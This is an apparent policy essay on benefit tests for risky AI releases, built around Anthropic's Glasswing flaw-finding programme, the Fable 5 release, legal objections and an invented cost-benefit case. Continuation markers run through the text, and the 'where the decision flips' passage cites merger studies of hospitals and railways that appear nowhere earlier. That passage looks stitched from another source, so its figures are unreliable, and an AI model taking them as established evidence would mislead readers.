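Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software for flaws, which it reports to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. In November the security company VulnCheck published a critical count based on Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

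Anthropic (2026) gives a higher number of fixes on its own dashboard. The table combines the two sets of figures for 2 November.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger, by VulnCheck's count | 217 |

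The success rate ranges from 0.6% (217 of all possible flaws) to 12% (629 of those reported), depending on the figures used. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compares the two counts and explains that Anthropic includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. VulnCheck counts only those with the status "fixed" in the ledger. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so neither company is a neutral judge.

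Anthropic's dashboard count is probably the better measure of fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) emphasizes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, but the number of patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629 over about the same period. VulnCheck also treats a surge in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that its own models found twice.

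Neither count includes fixes that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products. These may be a large part of the benefit, but outsiders can't check them.

VulnCheck's claim about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The data-transfer tool curl, which many programs use, received 45 reports. By early November its lead developer had analysed 34 of them, of which 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Claude also tends to exaggerate how serious flaws are. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high-severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

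A fair-share test would count this unpaid work as a harm to the maintainers. If each report takes three hours to check, the 5,087 reports would take about 15,000 hours, or roughly 24 hours for each of the 629 patched flaws. That may be worthwhile for the public, but the benefit goes to the software's users rather than to the maintainers who do the work.

The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of benefit. Anthropic itself considers patches a more reliable measure than confirmed flaws, but patches are slow to appear because maintainers need time to write them. According to Anthropic, maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by late May and 12% by early November.

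Counting patches can also mislead, because a patch protects only people who install it, and some patches don't work. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two advanced models to repair six complex flaws and found that they seldom did so completely without breaking something else. A count of patches also includes flaws that someone would soon have fixed anyway. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

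The number of prevented attacks would be the best measure of benefit, but nobody can count them directly. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. It takes this as a sign that the flaws were not very useful to attackers, but the same figure could mean that the fixes arrived in time.

The value of a fix also depends on attackers' ability to exploit the flaw. If attackers would have exploited one in 200 of the 629 patched flaws, the patches prevented about three from being exploited. If they had a model like Mythos Preview and could exploit one in ten, the patches prevented about 63. Glasswing therefore looks more useful when such models are more dangerous. A regulator should credit Anthropic with protection against models that attackers would have obtained anyway, but not against a danger that Anthropic's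 own releases create.

Anthropic could have chosen at random which eligible organisations got access first. Researchers could then have estimated how many attacks were prevented by comparing successful attacks on organisations with and without early access, and on their customers. Nobody has published such a comparison, so there is some evidence of Glasswing's outcomes after release but almost none of outcomes for the public, and the stopped bank transfer is a single anecdote.

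### What the release of Fable 5 changed

In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release models like Mythos Preview to the public. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with new safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The US government then forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for almost three weeks.

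The defenders had exclusive access to this class of Anthropic model for about nine weeks before Fable 5 came out. Openwall (2026) cites the dashboard from late May, when maintainers had patched only 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, so most of the known flaws were probably still open at the release. Unless the safeguards kept attackers from using Fable 5's hacking capabilities, the defenders' head start ended then, too early to do much good for open-source software.

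The release also changed what Anthropic would have to prove. Fable 5 can help people write, do research and build software without giving them the restricted hacking skills. Those benefits can't justify access to Mythos Preview, because people can get them more safely from Fable 5. To justify giving vetted defenders access, Anthropic would have to show that Mythos Preview can do security work that neither Fable 5 with safeguards nor an older model can do.

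Anthropic's own figures suggest that older models can do a lot of the work of patching software flaws. In May it reported that businesses had used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November with help from Glasswing. Anthropic attributes the difference to businesses fixing their own code, without having to wait for volunteers. The flaws they patched may have been less serious, but the comparison suggests that having more people to fix flaws would help at least as much as having a better model to find them.

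In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with another access programme and created three tiers of access (Todd, 2026, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). If Anthropic published the number of working fixes for each tier, a regulator could start to see what the more dangerous access adds, provided users in the different tiers were doing similar work.

### How many claims have strong evidence

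Nobody appears to have counted what share of AI developers' major benefit claims is supported by a controlled trial, outcomes measured after release or outcomes for outsiders. The closest figure is for AI medical devices, where fewer than 1% of the FDA's summaries reported patient outcomes. Some studies may exist that the summaries don't mention.

A proper count would need a list of claims from before the results were known, because developers can easily forget the claims that failed. The FDA had such a list when it reviewed older drugs after 1962, because companies had printed their claims on the labels. For AI, researchers could start with developers' model launch announcements. They would have to decide which claims are specific enough to test, such as "finds flaws that maintainers then fix". A claim like "makes the world's software safer" would qualify only if the developer said how to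 measure it.

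## A benefit test for risky AI: arguments and a worked case

Few scholars have proposed making AI developers prove a benefit, though many more want them to prove that their systems are safe. The two ideas are easy to confuse because both put the burden of proof on the developer.

### Proposals to put the burden on developers

The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale come closest to an exemption test. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), they propose treating high-risk AI as unlawful until the provider shows that it is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate and correctable. They had already outlined the idea in *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), where they suggested starting with the largest firms' most troubling practices.

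Most of this is proof of legality and quality, as in the EU's rules for high-risk systems. But in one of their examples, the applicant would also have to show a beneficial purpose. Researchers found that people who searched Bing for information about Parkinson's disease tended to have slight tremors in their mouse movements. Under Malgieri and Pasquale's scheme, a healthcare provider could get a licence to use this pattern for early diagnosis, while a company with no health reason for using it probably could not. The provider would not have to show how many patients would be diagnosed earlier or how much that would help them.

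Other proposals are based only on risk. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose requiring developers to show that they keep each kind of risk below a limit set by the regulator. Their illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled cyberattacks that create a major national security risk, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation. A useless model could therefore meet the limits even when a model that cures a disease does not.

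A safety case works in much the same way. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) assume that a system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly that it is safe enough. In their example, the developer has to argue that the system has less than a 1 in 10 million chance a year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although people who use them in other industries mostly think they do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that requiring safety cases could encourage developers to release models in phases.

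These proposals may require proof that nobody can yet provide. *Taking control* (2023) would ban AI development above a certain level of computing power unless the developer had proof of safety, but concedes that experts do not know how to prove that a system is safe. Buhl and colleagues say much the same about future systems with more dangerous capabilities.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, would divide the burden of proof between developers and the government. Developers would have to meet federal safety standards, and they would bear the burden when a safeguard's adequacy was in doubt, because work on the model would stop until they and the regulator settled the dispute. In an emergency, the government could halt a model immediately, but it would bear the burden of justifying a longer halt. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials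 asked a court to extend it, and the court would require substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent.

The proposals that test only for safety resemble American drug law before 1962, which required no proof that a drug worked. The argument for also requiring proof of benefit is that a safety limit still permits some risk. Suppose two models each have a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing a disaster. One helps hospitals stop cyberattacks and the other writes slightly better advertisements. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would permit both, regardless of their benefits.

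Supporters of a safety-only rule could reply that customers already test the benefits, since they won't pay for a useless model. Customers do test the benefits to themselves, but an advertiser has no reason to consider whether strangers should accept a risk for the sake of its advertisements.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want the law to target large companies that develop advanced AI, such as those spending over $1 billion a year on it, rather than individual models. They argue that rules based on the amount of computing power used in training can miss important models. OpenAI's small o1-mini model did better at coding and mathematics than many leading models of 2024, but almost certainly used too little computing power in training to fall under California's SB 1047.

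Rules that apply only to models with dangerous capabilities give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities, because finding one brings new legal duties. This is a serious objection to a benefit test that applies only to risky models.

The best reply is to combine the two approaches. Every large developer would have to let outsiders test its models, and the results would determine which releases need proof of benefit. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is compatible with this because they take no position on how demanding a company's duties should be. They accept that their approach could miss smaller companies if dangerous capabilities spread, so a spin-off with a specialised biology model might escape both the testing and the benefit test.

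### Free speech in the United States

American developers could argue that a licence to release a model is a licence to speak, which the First Amendment rarely allows the government to require. Their best precedent may be *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that the board had the burden of proving it could lawfully ban a film, and that it had to quickly either approve the film or go to court. If releasing a model is speech in the same sense, a law probably can't put the burden of proof on the developer.

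Malgieri and Pasquale compare an AI licence to a parade permit, which a city can require for street safety regardless of the marchers' message. They also cite a 2021 case in Illinois, where the face recognition company Clearview AI claimed a First Amendment right to collect and analyse data. The court found that the state's privacy law did not depend on the content of anyone's speech, so the court applied only intermediate scrutiny. Under that standard, a law must serve an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

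This reply works better for proof of safety than for proof of benefit. A city can refuse a parade permit because the route is dangerous, but not because the parade would benefit nobody. Legislators could reduce the legal risk by applying the benefit test only to a model's capabilities, such as writing a working cyberattack, and not to opinions in its output. American courts might still reject the test, especially for published weights. Malgieri and Pasquale expect the objection to be much weaker in the EU, Canada and Australia.

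### Benefits that nobody can foresee

A different objection is that nobody can know the benefits of a general-purpose model before people use it. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that legislators will struggle to foresee future uses, and that rules written around present ones may outlaw new and valuable ideas. OpenAI's Sam Altman has similarly argued that the only way to deal with risks properly is to "ship product and learn".

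A developer can't list every benefit in advance, but a benefit test wouldn't require that, because one well-supported use may be enough to justify the extra risk. Many unforeseen uses won't need the risky capability, so people can discover them with a safer version. A limited release may reveal uses that do need it.

The objection is strongest when a benefit depends on both the risky capability and a very large number of users, because a benefit test might block something valuable that no trial could have revealed. But unforeseen harms may also appear only at that scale, so ignorance about a model is a poor reason to release it in a form that nobody can withdraw.

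### Doubts about copying drug regulation

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, is cautious about applying the agency's approach to AI. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that a regulator can usually identify a drug by its molecule. Developers and users can change what an AI model does by training it further or connecting it to other software, so it is hard to say when the model becomes a new product. Drug regulators also know many of the side effects to look for, such as liver damage, whereas many of AI's risks and rewards are hard to imagine in advance. And a regulator may not find out that a developer has trained or tested a model.

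These are reasons to design the test carefully. Carpenter and Ezell think better testing methods could overcome some of the problems, and they don't conclude that approval is impossible. Measuring one claimed benefit is also easier than searching for every possible danger. Researchers can count how many software flaws companies fix with and without a model, even if they can't list everything an attacker might do with it.

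A remaining problem is that products can change after approval. A regulator could therefore approve a particular service, including its safeguards and user group, rather than the model alone. If the developer removed a safeguard or added a capability, it would have to show that the original evidence still applied.

### Liability or a trial release

Some economists would prefer to let developers release what they like and pay for any harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) compares this approach with a required trial. In the paper's model, a developer can release an AI system to some or all of the population in the first period, then decide in the second whether to continue. The system may harm people who don't use it, and an unregulated developer largely ignores that harm.

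If the developer and the public agree about the risk, making the developer pay for all the harm it causes keeps it from releasing too much. If the developer is more optimistic than the public, it expects to pay less than the public expects it to, so it still releases too much.

Suppose a release would be worth €100 million to users and earn the developer the same amount, but a harmful system would cost the public €1 billion. The public thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is harmful, so it expects a net loss of €100 million from a release. The developer puts the chance at 1%, so it expects to pay €10 million in damages and gain €90 million overall.

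Now suppose a small trial would show at negligible cost whether the system is harmful, but the delay would reduce the benefit to €80 million. By the public's estimate, a trial followed by release only if the system is safe is worth €64 million (80% of €80 million). The developer values that plan at €79 million but expects more from immediate release, so it prefers to release the system immediately, even though it would have to pay for all the harm.

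A regulator could in theory use a tax to correct for the developer's optimism, but it would have to know what the developer really believes. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator does best by deciding whether to require a trial and how many people can take part, then approving or withdrawing the system based on the results.

The result holds if the regulator acts on the public's beliefs about the risk, does not fear blame, and can reverse a release without lasting harm. The last assumption is plausible for many hosted models but wrong for published weights. Real developers could also go bankrupt before paying for a disaster, which makes liability weaker than in the model.

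### Four designs

Legislators have at least four options. The table compares them.

| Design | When the developer must prove a benefit | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No benefit test | Never | Cheap and simple | Permits risks that bring the people at risk nothing |
| Test for remaining serious risk | Before release, if safeguards leave a serious risk | Concentrates on the releases that matter | Developers may avoid finding risks |
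| Test for every powerful model | Before every such release | Hard to escape by not looking | Delays many harmless models |
| Provisional permission | After a limited release | Produces evidence from real use | Proof may never arrive |

*Certified Safe* (2024) shows what approval for every powerful model might involve, although it would require proof only of safety, not of benefits. A developer would need permission before training any model above a set amount of computing power, and would have to pass an agreed set of experiments before releasing it. The paper lists the extra cost to developers as a major challenge, along with the risk that safe models would also fall above the threshold.

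Requiring proof of benefit as well would raise that cost. Suppose developers want to release 100 powerful models a year, safeguards leave a serious risk in ten of them, and a benefit study costs €5 million. Testing every model would cost €500 million a year, and testing only the ten would cost €50 million. In the other 90 studies, developers would be justifying risks that the safeguards had already dealt with.

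Provisional permission is less burdensome before release but relies on the developer to finish the work afterward. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. The permission should therefore end automatically if the developer doesn't provide the proof.

The test for remaining serious risk is the best general rule, provided outsiders do the safety testing. Provisional permission is a useful addition when only real use can provide the evidence, but it should cover only hosted models, not published weights.

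### An invented case

Suppose a developer has a model that finds flaws in software and writes working attacks that exploit them. The developer can offer anyone a safeguarded version that finds flaws but refuses to write attacks. It also wants to give 500 vetted organisations access to the full model through its own servers. Outside testers conclude that a serious risk remains, because criminals might steal an account or deceive the people who do the vetting.

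The developer claims that its plan would lead to fixes for 10,000 flaws in a year. It estimates that attackers would otherwise have exploited 1% of these flaws, at an average cost to the public of €2 million each. The claimed benefit is therefore 100 prevented attacks, worth €200 million. The safeguarded version alone would lead to 6,000 fixes, worth €120 million.

The table compares the possible releases over one year, with benefits and harms in millions of euros. All the figures are invented.

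| Release | Claimed benefit | Expected harm | Chance of a major disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded version only | 120 | 10 | 1 in 1 million |
| Safeguarded version, plus full model for vetted organisations | 200 | 50 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Full model for anyone | 230 | 150 | 1 in 20,000 |

The regulator first applies an absolute limit. If it uses Wasil and colleagues' illustrative figure of 1 in 100,000 as a yearly limit, it must forbid giving the full model to anyone, whatever the benefit. The developer's plan is within that limit, but it would fail a limit of 1 in 1 million, whatever its benefits. The regulator also forbids publishing the weights, because nobody could withdraw them.

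Next, the regulator compares the plan with the safeguarded version. Adding the full model for vetted organisations brings €80 million in extra benefit and €40 million in extra harm. The developer has to defend these figures, not the full €200 million.

The regulator then looks at who gets the extra benefit and who bears the extra harm.

| Group | Extra benefit claimed | Extra harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
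| Vetted organisations and their customers | 50 | 10 | +40 |
| Other people who depend on the software | 30 | 26 | +4 |
| Volunteers who maintain the software | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Total | 80 | 40 | +40 |

The volunteers lose time checking the extra reports. Money can make up for that loss, so the regulator requires the developer to pay them €4 million. The plan then passes a no-net-loss rule if the developer's claims are accurate.

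### Where the decision flips

Realization rates from the merger studies can serve as a low case (25%, the low end for hospital savings in the industry's own study) and a high case (116%, for the railway merger). The next table shows the extra benefit at these rates and at the two break-even points between them.

| Realization rate | Extra benefit | Net result for everyone | Net result for other people who depend on the software |
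|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 | −20 | −18.5 |
| 50% | 40 | 0 | −11 |
| 87% | 70 | +30 | 0 |
| 116% | 93 | +53 | +9 |

The regulator should refuse the plan at 25% and permit it at 116%. The threshold for permitting it is 50% under a total-benefit rule and 87% under a no-net-loss rule. The second threshold is higher because people outside the vetted organisations get a smaller share of the benefit and most of the harm.

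Between those two rates, the plan does more good than harm but leaves outsiders worse off. At 60%, for example, they lose €8 million. The developer could still save the plan by helping small organisations install the fixes, if that reduced the outsiders' harm by at least €8 million.

The regulator doesn't know the realization rate in advance, so it also needs a standard of proof. Suppose for simplicity that the rate will be either 25% or 116%. Wrongly permitting the plan costs the outsiders €18.5 million, and wrongly refusing it costs them about €9 million. By the threshold formula, the regulator should permit the plan only if it is at least 68% sure of the high rate. If it counted everyone's gains and losses together, 27% would be enough.

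Suppose the regulator starts with a 30% probability that the high rate is right, matching the share of claims that passed in the review of older drugs. Under the total-benefit rule, it would approve the plan without more evidence. To protect the outsiders, it needs evidence about five times as likely to appear if the high rate is right as if it is wrong. A well-run trial might provide that, but a benchmark score or a list of satisfied customers probably would not.

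### A trial and an expiry date

Suppose the developer's early evidence makes the high rate only 50% likely. Immediate permission for a year would then have an expected cost to outsiders of about €5 million, so the regulator should not grant it. It could instead allow a three-month trial with 50 of the 500 organisations, chosen at random from those that apply.

If the trial showed which rate was right, the regulator could permit full access for the remaining nine months only if the rate was high. The expected gain to outsiders would be about €3 million, after counting the small expected harm from the trial. That is better than refusing the plan or approving it immediately.

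Three months may be long enough to count working fixes, but not to measure prevented attacks, so the regulator would have to estimate some of the benefit and check that estimate later. It could let the full permission expire at the end of the year unless the developer showed a realization rate of at least 87%. It should also update the comparison with the safeguarded version, which might by then do most of the same work.

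### The cost of delay

If the trial takes three months and the review takes two, full access starts five months late. At the high realization rate, each month of full access is worth about €4.4 million more than it costs, so the delay costs up to €22 million. At the low rate, the delay avoids about €8 million in net losses.

The loss could be larger if defenders have only a short time before attackers get similar tools. A five-month test would have used up most of Mythos Preview's estimated seven-month lead at exploiting flaws.

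According to Carpenter and Ezell, the main burden of this kind of regulation is the required experiments, not the official decision. The developer could therefore save time by running the benefit trial alongside later safety tests, once it had shown that a small trial was safe enough. The regulator could also agree on what to measure before the developer finished the model. During an attack, the regulator might allow emergency access for a few days to a strictly limited group of users.

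### Who could game the test

The developer has the most to gain from manipulating the test. It could make the safeguarded version worse than necessary so that the full model appeared to add more. Outside engineers could check for this by trying to improve the safeguarded version. The developer could also select organisations that already fix flaws quickly and credit the model with their success. Choosing the trial's organisations at random would prevent this.

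A developer could also promise to fix many flaws and later report how many it found instead, although finding flaws is easier than fixing them. The permission should specify in advance what will be measured and how to treat fixes that don't work and flaws that someone else had already reported.

Vetted organisations would have a reason to exaggerate the benefit if good results let them keep the model. Competitors might exaggerate the danger to delay a rival, or claim that their own product is a safer alternative. The regulator should require evidence from both, including a working demonstration of any alternative a competitor proposes.

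Whoever checks the evidence might favour the industry too. US officials are considering an industry-run body that would write and enforce binding rules for AI developers under government supervision. Lawfare notes that critics expect such a body either to serve the industry or to produce stifling rules. ARI proposes starting with government examiners and later allowing private ones. In the final phase, the developer would choose one private examiner for each kind of risk and the government would assign another. A benefit test could use the same arrangement, with both examiners working from the same data and publishing their conclusions separately.
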